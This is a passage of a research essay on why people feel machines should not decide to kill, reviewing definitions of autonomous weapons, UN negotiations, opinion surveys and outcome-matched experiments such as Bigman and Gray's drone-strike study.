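# Why people feel that machines should not decide to kill

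## What is the intuition, and what could explain it?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Countries are already developing and using such weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Many people feel that no machine should decide to kill a human being. Some would object even if the machine killed exactly the people a soldier would have killed, and the usual complaint that machines make mistakes does not explain this stronger view.

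Suppose a multinational force learns that insurgents are training near a village, and its commander sends a drone to find and attack them. A pilot at a distant base searches the area through the drone's camera, picks out a hut where five insurgents are sleeping, and fires a missile. It kills the five insurgents and a farmer standing by the wall. Now suppose the commander sends a drone without a pilot. A computer program searches the same area, picks out the same hut, and fires the same missile. The same six people die, and nobody on the ground could tell the two strikes apart.

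Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) put a similar choice to 999 American adults in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. In their scenario, a commander fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria could send either a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one whose program does. The researchers did not specify how many people would die. If the same people die either way, as in the example above, someone who still finds the machine's strike worse must object to something other than who died.

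### What the intuition covers

The intuition against machine killing is that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person, whatever the results. It concerns the decision, since electronics steer the missile in both strikes and the only difference is whether a person or a machine chose the hut. "Wrong in itself" is a weaker claim than "never permissible". Someone can think there is something wrong with every machine decision to kill and still accept one that spares a hundred civilians, just as someone can think lying is wrong and still lie to a murderer to protect his intended victim.

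A pacifist condemns both strikes and so has no special objection to the program. Rosendorf and colleagues warn that polls on "killer robots" often give no context and may therefore pick up general pacifism. Comparing attitudes to autonomous weapons with attitudes to remote-controlled ones, which are uncrewed but have a human operator who chooses each target, helps separate pacifism from an objection to autonomy. Anyone who objects to war as such should object to both kinds of weapon about equally.

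The same comparison sets aside objections to drones in general, because both drones kill from a distance and at no risk to the side that sends them. That distance does trouble people. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published without endorsing it, a campaigner against autonomous weapons calls remote-control killing "deeply disturbing" because anger seems to be absent from it. But he thinks the drone operator is still a human being who accepts responsibility for killing another, and that an autonomous weapon would take away even that.

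Distrust of the technology is harder to separate out. Many people expect a program to make more target misidentifications than a human would, meaning attacks on civilians or other protected people mistaken for lawful targets. The two strikes above involve the same error, an attack on one farmer. Researchers make the same comparison in an outcome-matched experiment, a study in which a human and a machine cause the same result, so that only the decider differs.

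Some people may object to machines deciding to kill because they dislike artificial intelligence or military force in general. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. They separately measured how beneficial people thought AI was, how hawkish they were, and whether they rejected lethal autonomy on principle. Belief in the benefits of AI best predicted support across the six uses, followed by hawkishness. Principled opposition played a limited part overall and mattered most for fully autonomous lethal force. That pattern fits the idea that people object specifically to machines deciding to kill. It is not strong proof, because asking whether machines may make life-and-death decisions is close to asking whether one supports a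 weapon that makes them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Diplomats have spent years trying to define lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2026, the 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty for negotiating limits on particular weapons, agreed on the basic elements of a definition (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). An earlier draft by the treaty's group of government experts, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

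Before the group adopted its text, its chair said that the wording is based on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected versions based on a system's purpose or primary function, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The chair also said that people planning an attack determine the group of targets themselves if they pick a particular enemy formation, but that a weapon falls under the definition if they give it only a category and it works out which objects in that category to attack. "Insurgents near the village" is such a category, so in the second strike the program chooses the targets.

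Defining autonomous weapons by what they can do suits a treaty, since inspectors can examine a machine more easily than they can reconstruct a decision. But the intuition is about whether a machine decided to kill. If a pilot picks a hut as the target and a drone hits it, no machine has decided to kill anyone, even if the drone could have chosen the target itself.

Some autonomous weapons target equipment rather than people. Rosendorf and colleagues give the example of the Israeli Harpy, which waits in the air, detects enemy radar signals and dives on their source. Once it finds a signal that matches its settings, the people who launched it can no longer stop it. Its target is the radar, though the crew beside it may die. Mines and automatic air defences also act without a person choosing each target, which raises the separate question of whether someone who accepts them can consistently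 reject newer weapons.

### Contingent and non-contingent objections

A contingent objection is one that better technology could remove, such as a high error rate, while a non-contingent objection would remain even if the machine performed perfectly. Rosendorf and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, among others. They infer that attitudes based on contingent objections may change as machines improve, but that those based on non-contingent objections are less likely to.

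A contingent objection can still be strong. If no program can tell a farmer from an insurgent for the next thirty years, the objection is decisive for those thirty years. The intuition defined above, however, is non-contingent, because it holds whatever the results.

The objection about responsibility can fall on either side of the line. Rosendorf and colleagues say that its place depends on whether one treats responsibility as a matter of strict liability or of principled justice. Strict liability makes a party answer for a harm without proof of fault, and a legislature could impose it on whoever deploys the weapon. But if justice requires someone who actually deserves the blame, passing a law cannot meet that requirement. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes a wrongful harm and no one can justly be blamed for it. A machine that never did wrongful harm would never create such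 a gap, so in that sense the objection does depend on error. But no one expects a faultless weapon, and the objection would survive any improvement that engineers are likely to make.

A dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows how easily public debate mixes the two kinds of objection. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed and Claude's use allowed "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the government had threatened to drop the company from its systems, label it a "supply chain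 risk" and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits.

Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons because of present limits that could be overcome, not because he opposes machines that kill in principle. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". His first objection was that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough", and he said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. His second was that without proper oversight such weapons cannot match the critical judgment of trained troops. He tied this to the lack of guardrails, "which don't exist today", rather than to something machines lack by nature.

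Amodei objected to mass surveillance on different grounds. He called it incompatible with democratic values, and he feared it because powerful AI would do it well, assembling scattered data into a full picture of anyone's life. That objection grows stronger as the technology improves. He could have argued about weapons in the same way but did not. The Pentagon did not defend machine killing either, and DW reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied wanting to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Neither side stated or rejected the intuition that machines should not decide to kill.

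### Why the law takes an interest

Public feeling about a weapon can bear on whether it is lawful. The Martens Clause, a provision of the Hague Conventions that also appears in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, refers to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" as standards for means of warfare that no treaty expressly forbids. Campaigners for a ban argue that widespread opposition to autonomous weapons counts against them under the clause. Lawyers disagree about whether it prohibits weapons that offend the public conscience or only obliges states to take that conscience into account. In Good Authority, the political scientist Charli Carpenter described the opposing case, that public opinion is fickle, divided and easy to manipulate, and may rest on self-interest or on fears born of hype. Carpenter herself argued that researchers can measure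 the public conscience and test whether principles of humanity drive it. If she is right, the cause of the intuition has legal weight, because an aversion that comes from concern for the victims fits the word "conscience" better than one that comes from films about robot uprisings.

As of December 2026, the UN talks have produced no binding rules, only a November agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

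### Cause, justification and policy

People who argue about the intuition are often answering different questions. The first is what causes it, a psychological question that surveys and experiments can help to answer. The second is whether it is justified, which is a question for moral philosophy and can't be settled by a survey, since a large majority can be wrong. The third is what governments should do about it. That depends on the first two answers and on much else, such as whether anyone could verify a ban and how many civilians the weapons would kill or spare.

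In his essay for ICRAC, the campaigner reports that almost everyone who considered the idea of machines taking the decision to kill found it abhorrent. He proposes to use this repugnance as the "engine" of a movement for a ban. He says that when the committee declared machine decisions to use force unacceptable, it was declaring a new principle, and did not claim that law, philosophy or science could prove the belief true. That is candid, and moral argument has to start from some unproved principle. But the repugnance does not justify the principle merely because many people share it, and an opponent who does not share it has so far been given no reason to change his mind.

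A causal story does not refute the intuition either. Someone may have learned from a film that torture is wrong, but it is still wrong. A causal story undermines a belief only if it is a debunking explanation, which means that its truth would remove people's reason to trust the belief. If people recoil from the second strike only because they assume that the program kills more farmers, then learning that it does not should take away their reason for recoiling. But if they recoil because nobody weighed the farmer's life, they still have that reason after learning that the program does not kill more farmers.

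Governments can also set policy for reasons other than whether machine killing is wrong. A government might restrict autonomous weapons because its soldiers and voters would not tolerate them, without taking a view on whether the voters are right. Or it might accept that machine killing is wrong in itself and build the weapons anyway because it fears an enemy who has them.

### Five explanations and what they predict

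The simplest possible explanation is that people expect machines to make mistakes. Rosendorf and colleagues cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who describes two common intuitions about autonomous machines: that they are reliable and precise, and that they run amok. People with the second intuition would reject the program because they expect it to kill more farmers. The essay for ICRAC disputes this explanation. Its author reasons that if error were the central concern, the remedy would be regulation and a slow introduction until the technology was good enough, and campaigners would have no reason to ask for a ban. This is a fair inference about campaigners, but it tells us little about the wider public, for whom he offers no data.

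Other explanations locate the wrong in the killing itself. According to the dignity explanation, a program treats a human being as a data point and cannot grasp what a death means. A related explanation is that no person intends the death. Until now, the same essayist writes, conflict "has consisted solely of willful human deeds", but in the second strike nobody meant those particular people to die. A killing can be intended and still show the victim no respect, as when a sniper despises the person he shoots. A soldier who fires at a hillside he believes is empty and kills a shepherd intends no death. If the absence of an intending killer is what disturbs people, that accident should disturb them in a similar way to the program.

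The responsibility explanation concerns what happens after the farmer's death, when his family asks who will answer for it. One variant is based on a retribution gap, a situation in which people want someone punished for a harm but no one deserves punishment.

Finally, the machine may simply frighten or repel people. Risk psychologists call a hazard a "dread risk" when people feel it is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The machine may also seem uncanny, a feeling closer to disgust. Carpenter found both reactions in the comments of Americans who opposed autonomous weapons, one of whom called the idea "creepy and inhumane". She called the sense that the idea is just wrong the "ugh factor", a phrase she borrowed from Peter Asaro, another speaker at the UN talks.

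Each explanation predicts that some changes to the story of the strike will weaken the aversion and that others will make no difference.

| Explanation | What people object to | What should weaken the aversion | What should leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The machine will kill more of the wrong people | Believable evidence that it is as accurate as a human operator, which should remove the aversion altogether | Naming an accountable officer; a more familiar-looking machine |
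| Dignity | A program treats a person as a data point | A human being who considers this particular person before the weapon fires; use against equipment only | Equal accuracy; naming an accountable officer |
| No intending killer | Nobody means this person to die | A human being who picks the victim and intends the death, even if a machine carries it out | Equal accuracy; punishment afterwards |
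| Responsibility | Nobody can justly take the blame for a wrongful death | Naming an officer who will answer for unlawful deaths; certainty that only lawful targets will die | Equal accuracy, as long as some wrongful deaths remain; a more familiar-looking machine |
| Dread and uncanniness | The machine feels uncontrollable or eerie | Familiarity; predictable behaviour; a dependable way to switch it off | Naming an accountable officer; a statistic about equal accuracy |

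The explanation from error is contingent on how well the machine performs, while those from dignity and the missing intention are not. Dread doesn't fit either category well, because a flawless machine might still seem eerie and people might get used to a mediocre one.

These explanations make distinct predictions, but no experiment can separate them perfectly. One person may hold several of these objections at once and still feel the aversion when one is removed. A single change to the story can also bear on two explanations. Rosendorf and colleagues told some participants about accountable officers whose job was to minimise the risk to civilians, which a reader might take as information about accuracy as well as blame.

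If people switch to the autonomous drone on hearing that it kills fewer civilians, they may never have had the intuition, or they may have it but think saving the extra lives matters more. A study can distinguish these possibilities only if the risks are equal and participants believe they are.

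## How common is the objection, and what reasons do people give?

Surveys can show how many people object to autonomous weapons and what reasons they give, but few compare human and machine attacks that have the same results. Their totals therefore mix people who have the intuition against machine killing with people who only expect machines to make more mistakes.

### How many people object

In 2013 Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov about letting machines make lethal targeting decisions. As she reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, 55% opposed the idea, 26% at least somewhat favoured it and 18% were not sure. Nearly 40% of all respondents opposed it strongly. Opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right. It was also higher among soldiers, veterans and military families than among the general public,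 and highest among active-duty troops, although a sample of 1,000 Americans contains few of them.

Some people had argued that campaigners were creating the fear by talking about "killer robots". To test this, Carpenter asked half her sample about weapons in dry military language and the other half about "lethal robots". The answers differed by less than the survey's margin of error, so the label made little difference, though people may still have had films in mind when they answered.

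In November and December 2018, the market research company Ipsos asked 18,795 adults in 26 countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons, and that they differ from today's drones, whose targets humans select. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) reports that 61% opposed their use, 22% supported it and 17% were not sure. A similar Ipsos study in January 2017 had found 56% opposed.

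Human Rights Watch commissioned the 2018 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. The word "moral" in the question may also have made people more likely to give a moral answer. But the question is clear about how autonomous weapons differ from drones, which many polls are not.

Opponents outnumbered supporters in 24 of the 26 countries. Opposition was highest in Turkey (78%), South Korea (74%) and Hungary (74%). Israelis split evenly at 41% each, and in India 50% supported the weapons while 37% opposed them. Ipsos cautions that its online panels in India, Turkey, China and several other countries are more affluent and better connected than the general population.

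More recent American polls have had very different results, depending on the question. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a Gallup survey in which 48% opposed the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. In the summer of 2025, University of Maryland researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments from both sides. Afterwards, 74% favoured a treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% a year earlier.

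In a poll by ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, only 21% of respondents wanted their country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Another 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even the research. In a poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75% wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions about lethal force (Rocco, *New Poll*).

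The drop from Carpenter's 55% to Ipsos's 52% in 2018 and Gallup's 48% may not mean that Americans' opposition has fallen, because Ipsos asked about using the weapons in war and Gallup asked about developing them. Someone who wants the research done but the weapons kept out of battle would oppose the first and support the second.

### Which military uses people reject

A single question about autonomous weapons cannot show whether people dislike the autonomy, the killing or the combination. Jungherr and colleagues varied both autonomy and killing in their survey, which Ipsos ran between 28 January and 2 March 2026 with 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

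Three of the uses were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. The other three involved lethal force: identifying possible targets for future air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and controlling a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

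Respondents in every country rated that autonomous defence system lowest. They rated the lethal uses below the non-lethal ones, and removing the human lowered support more when the use was lethal. The table gives average ratings for three of the six uses. Its last column gives average agreement, also from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

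| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI suggests attack options | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
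| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. People who believe machines should *never* make such decisions without human control should rate the autonomous system at or near 1, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom.

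The wording may partly explain this. The statement is about life and death, while the system defends against "enemy units", which a reader might picture as tanks or missiles. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they described a defensive weapon and expect an offensive one to be more strongly linked to principled opposition. It is also easier to agree with a principle in the abstract than to apply it when one's own side is under attack. Some respondents may also think that killing by machines is wrong in itself but sometimes permissible.

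The averages in the table probably also leave out some opponents, so they may make the public look somewhat more accepting than it is. They cover only people who gave a rating, and respondents could instead say they were unable to assess a use. The share who said this about all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and people with stronger principled opposition were more likely to do so.

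Principled opposition predicts how people rate the autonomous system, though not very strongly. Jungherr and colleagues measured it with the statement in the table and two others, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. A respondent one standard deviation higher on this measure rated the autonomous system 0.17 points lower, other things equal. For the six uses together, the difference was only 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Belief in the benefits of AI was a much stronger predictor even for the autonomous system, with a difference of 0.74 points toward higher ratings. The researchers had not planned to analyze that system separately, so this evidence is weaker than their main results.

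Differences between countries are less certain than the ranking of uses within each country, because people in different places may use a seven-point scale differently. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* also reports higher support in China than in the United States, Brazil or Germany. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, however, 60% of Chinese respondents opposed the weapons, close to the 26-country average. The questions and samples differ too much to show whether Chinese opinion has changed.

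### When a rival builds them first

People who see large risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that these people may also expect an enemy to have AI, and not want their own country to go without it.

Gallup's survey gives some support to that idea. When Americans were asked to suppose that other nations had developed autonomous weapons first, support for American development rose from 39% to 53%, and opposition fell from 48% to 32%. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that strong support roughly doubled to 25%, and that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults from 25 April to 5 May 2025.

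An experiment with 2,500 Americans, reported in *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), produced a similar result. Telling participants that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons raised support for them. It had no effect on support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

The people who switched may still have had a real objection. Gallup asked what their country should develop, and a person can think a weapon is wrong and still want it if an enemy has it. Many people take this view of nuclear weapons. This view would also explain how large majorities can favour a treaty, since a treaty would bind the rival too. Still, a government can infer only so much from opposition in peacetime, because much of it may disappear once an enemy has the weapons, even if people's moral judgment stays the same.

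### The reasons opponents give

Carpenter asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words and sorted the comments by theme. In a first pass through 500 comments, opponents most often said that machines cannot judge a situation as well as humans can. Many also mentioned accountability, empathy or machine error, besides the fear and disgust already described.

In her later analysis for Good Authority, three of the four most common labels for opponents' comments were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". Some opponents gave practical reasons, such as the danger that terrorists would hack the weapons or a future tyrant would use them against Americans. Very few mentioned a robot uprising.

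Carpenter called the main pattern "human nationalism". On the blog Duck of Minerva, she described it as the idea that humans should perform certain acts themselves and that it is "just wrong" to outsource death, "whether rational or not". Of all the themes in her data, this is the closest to the intuition that machines should not decide to kill.

The comments themselves are less clear. One opponent wrote that "killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack". No improvement in accuracy would answer that objection, at least if no machine could ever have a conscience. But a respondent who had served in the military wrote that a human could see that supposed enemy fighters were a group of children, while a machine would not. This objection is about misidentifying targets, and a program that could recognise children would answer it. Both people think that humans have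 something machines lack, so a label such as "humanity" or "judgment" can easily cover both objections.

In Carpenter's sample, most supporters of autonomous weapons wanted to protect American troops or national security. Hardly any argued that these weapons might commit fewer war crimes, although some experts do. Opponents did worry about civilians, but the two sides were mostly not arguing about which kind of weapon would kill fewer of them.

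Ipsos gave opponents a list of reasons and let them choose more than one. The most popular, at 66%, was that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Opponents also said the weapons would be unaccountable (54%), subject to technical failures (45%), illegal (21%) and too expensive (10%). People chose about two reasons on average, so many must have combined a moral objection with a practical one.

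The ranking of reasons varied by country. In Argentina and Mexico, about three-quarters of opponents cited the lack of accountability, well above the share who cited the crossing of a moral line. Technical failure worried 65% of opponents in Australia but only 17% in Turkey.

The most popular answer, that machines should not be allowed to kill, is also the least informative, because it states the objection without giving a reason for it. People would choose it if they thought that being killed by a program is an insult to the victim's dignity, if they thought that a killing requires a person who intends it, or if they simply found the idea revolting. None of these reasons was a separate option on the list.

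### Moral conviction and concern for outcomes

In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) sort people's reasoning about autonomous weapons into four categories, based on whether it involves moral conviction and whether it concerns the weapon's inherent characteristics or the outcomes of using it. An objection can therefore be moral and still depend on those outcomes.

The drone strike that killed five insurgents and a farmer can illustrate the different reasons for objecting. One opponent is morally convinced that a machine must not choose who dies, whatever happens to the farmer. A second is just as morally convinced, but she cares about the farmer's life and would accept the machine if it spared him. A third has no moral conviction on the subject but dislikes the idea of a weapon without an operator. A fourth thinks the program will miss the insurgents and waste an expensive missile.

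Only the first opponent has the intuition against machine killing. The second may feel as strongly and use the same moral language, but evidence that the machine kills fewer civilians should change her mind. A pollster who offered "moral line" as an answer could easily count them together.

Horowitz and Maxey tested their categories in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American academic survey. They found that moral conviction was common, that people opposed the weapons for varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. They argue that the two distinctions affect how stable people's attitudes are. If they are right, two countries with the same level of opposition today could react very differently to a weapon that proved to spare civilians.

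According to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded the possible risks and benefits. It is plausible that some people reason about weapons in the same way, although the consequences of a missile are harder to ignore than those of a computer-generated painting.

### Does the machine decide at all?

All these surveys assume that an autonomous weapon makes a decision. Many engineers who work on self-driving cars doubt that a machine really does. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *‘That’s just weird’*, interviewed 46 experts between March 2022 and July 2023 about cars that might have to choose whom to kill in an unavoidable collision. Thirty-three had worked directly on developing or testing such cars, ten worked in related fields and three were regulators. The study is about cars, whose makers do not want anyone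 to die, whereas killing is often the purpose of a weapon.

Sixteen of the experts attributed a fatal decision to something outside the car, most often the people who designed it. One said that "decisions are not made by AI, they're made by the designers of the AI". Another compared the car to a lion, which can kill you but which nobody thinks of as following or breaking moral rules. The other 30 experts did not raise the subject, so their views on it are unknown.

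If the designers make the decision, a human has decided, only much earlier and without knowing who would die, whereas if the machine is like a lion, nobody has decided. Someone who accepts either view can still object to autonomous weapons, but not on the grounds that a machine decides to kill. It might instead be wrong to decide on a death so far in advance, or to release something that kills without being able to decide.

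Other experts did think the car would be making a decision, and they disliked the idea. Some said that a car lacks empathy, intuition or a moral compass. One found the idea of a machine with a moral compass "just weird", which gave the study its title. Another regretted that every car would respond to a situation in the same way, while human drivers would each decide differently. Six worried that nobody could see how the car had reached its decision.

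Other experts preferred the car to a human driver, some only if they could find out how it would decide. One argued that writing the rules in code would force people to state their principles. So even people who know the technology well disagree about what, if anything, makes the machine's decision worse.

### How far to trust the reasons

People may not know why they object. Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, points out that moral attitudes are often unconscious and therefore hard to put into words. A woman who recoils at the thought of a program picking out the hut may tell an interviewer that it could kill civilians, because that is an obvious and respectable answer. The researcher would then record an objection about accuracy, although no improvement in accuracy would reassure her. Conversely, a man who mainly fears malfunctions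 might choose the "moral line" from a list because it sounds more serious.

The way researchers ask also affects which reason people give most often. Carpenter's respondents wrote their own answers and most often mentioned human judgment. Ipsos gave respondents a list that didn't include human judgment, and they most often chose the statement that letting machines kill crosses a moral line.

Many people have hardly thought about the subject before a pollster calls. Horowitz said that some of their answers might be what the political scientist John Zaller calls "non-attitudes", opinions people do not really hold. He argued that public opinion was still malleable, because support rose in his own experiment when he presented the weapons more favourably. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter called that result unsurprising and objected that he had asked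 people to think only about military necessity, whereas her open question let them weigh it against their moral concerns. Her objection is reasonable, but an open question cannot reveal a motive that people are unaware of.

Horowitz also notes that a question about autonomous weapons measures attitudes to weapons as well as to autonomy. Carpenter, Ipsos and Gallup did not report how the same people felt about a remote-controlled weapon, so readers can't tell how many of the objectors would oppose any weapon.

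The survey by Jungherr and colleagues gives a rough measure of the objection to autonomy itself, because respondents rated one lethal use in which AI only suggests attacks and another in which it carries them out. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average rating was lower for the second use by 0.65 points in Germany, 0.52 in the United States and 0.22 in Taiwan. These differences don't isolate autonomy, because only one of the uses is a defence system, and respondents could have assumed that the autonomous system would kill more of the wrong people.

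## Does a death seem worse when a machine decided it and the outcome is the same?

Researchers can remove that assumption, at least for a single attack, by telling participants exactly who died. Participants then still object strongly to letting a machine decide, but it is much less clear that they think the death itself is worse.

### What an outcome-matched experiment measures

In the strike on the hut, five insurgents and a farmer die. A researcher could write two versions of this story that differ only in whether a pilot or a program picks the hut, and give each participant one version at random. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in politics, views on war and trust in technology. If the people who read about the program condemn the strike more, the cause is probably the change from pilot to program or something they inferred from it.

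The researcher still has to choose between asking how wrong it was to fire the missile, whether anyone should let a program make decisions like this, and which decider the participant would pick.

People can give different answers to these questions without contradicting themselves. Suppose a judge decides a case by tossing a coin and frees an innocent man. Freeing him was right, but nobody should let a judge decide that way. A patient may also think two surgeons equally fit to operate and still choose the one she has met.

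The intuition against machine killing is about who decides, so asking whether a machine may decide measures it most directly. But people may answer by guessing how the machine would perform in future. Asking how wrong the act was avoids some of this guessing, since the act is over. However, someone who thinks the wrong lay in handing the decision to a program might not think that firing the missile was any worse than if a person had decided. Asking people to choose who should decide shows which they prefer, but not how strongly.

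In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka described strikes in which weapons with different degrees of autonomy killed civilians. They asked Americans whether they approved of the strike, how ethical it was and who was to blame for the deaths.

### A missile that kills four children

For *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) recruited 242 adults in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In their story, an American military drone over Baghdad detects a man who matches the description of a known terrorist and is hiding in a crowded suburb. Either Colonel Jones or a computer system called CompNet decides to fire a missile at him despite the danger to civilians. The missile fails to kill the man but kills four children on their way to school.

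Participants then rated how much they agreed that it was appropriate for the decider to make these decisions, that the decider should be the one to make them, and that the decider should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a permissibility score from 1 to 5. The colonel averaged 2.97 and CompNet 1.69, a gap of more than one standard deviation, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

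The story also described the colonel as having a great capacity for emotional compassion and CompNet as "totally lacking" in it, which could have led participants to rate the machine lower. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the experiment with 243 participants and left those descriptions out. The gap narrowed only slightly, with ratings of 2.77 for the colonel and 1.65 for CompNet.

They also tested whether people would accept the machine's decision if the strike succeeded. Using the original descriptions, they gave 485 people either the story above or one in which the missile kills the terrorist and causes only minor injuries to a few civilians. The good outcome raised the average score across the two deciders from 2.37 to 3.08. But the colonel still scored higher than CompNet, averaging 3.53 to 1.90 across both outcomes, and the size of this gap did not differ significantly by outcome.

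On this scale, who made the decision mattered more than twice as much as whether four children died. This is understandable because participants were rating who should make such decisions, not how bad the strike was, and a single success or failure is weak evidence about who should decide.

Even the successful strike injured people, so Bigman and Gray also tested a case with a better outcome. In their story, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed for life unless he has an operation with a 5% chance of killing him. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate, and the child lives and regains control of his body. The 239 participants still rated the doctor higher than the computer, although the story didn't mention emotions in either.

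The table shows these results alongside others on the same scale.

| Decision | What participants read about the outcome | Human's score | Machine's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Nothing | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | Nothing | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Risky surgery, emotions not mentioned | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
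| Missile strike | Four children die and the terrorist survives | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Missile strike, compassion not mentioned | Four children die and the terrorist survives | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 |
| Missile strike, both outcomes combined | Either the failure above or a success | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

The aversion does not seem to depend on killing. The gap was about as wide for parole decisions, which kill nobody, as for the missile strike with the widest gap. It was narrower for surgery, but the stories differ in too many ways to say why. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they did not test whether people feel the same about non-moral decisions. Their participants may have been generally reluctant to let machines make serious decisions, and the intuition against machine killing may be part of that reluctance.

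### Whether a missing mind explains the gap

Bigman and Gray think people reject machines partly because machines lack a full human mind. They distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel pain, fear and the like. Participants rated the decider on both from 1 to 5. In the first missile experiment, the colonel scored 3.62 for agency and CompNet 2.63. For experience, the colonel scored 3.28 and CompNet 1.16.

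The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one difference goes along with another. Differences in perceived experience accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in permissibility, and differences in perceived agency for about a sixth. The rest of the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. In the repeat without the descriptions of compassion, experience's share fell to about half and agency's rose to more than a third. When the surgery was successful, only agency made a significant contribution.

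These figures do not prove that the lack of a mind causes the aversion. Nearly everyone gave CompNet the lowest rating for experience, so the estimate for experience depends mostly on differences among the people who read about the colonel. Those who rated his capacity to feel higher also tended to consider him more fit to decide. People might instead reject CompNet because it lacks a military rank, a legal status or a human body.

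Bigman and Gray tested the idea more directly by varying the decider's mental capacities. In one experiment, 485 participants read about a Colonel Jones with high or low agency and high or low experience. He scored 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low. So people care about both capacities, at least in a human officer.

Presenting the machine as able to feel worked less well. Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of the medical computer. Some heard it speak expressively and say it could feel emotions, while others heard it speak flatly and say it had none. Permissibility ratings hardly differed, at 2.43 for the emotional computer and 2.29 for the flat one. Few listeners can have believed the expressive computer had emotions, because they rated its capacity to feel at only 1.95 out of 5. Bigman and Gray also suspect that a machine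 that seems to feel may unsettle people, which would cancel out any gain.

### A pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers

The permissibility score does not show whether people thought the strike was worse when CompNet ordered it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked people directly how wrong a killing was. They recruited 398 people and excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. That left 307: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

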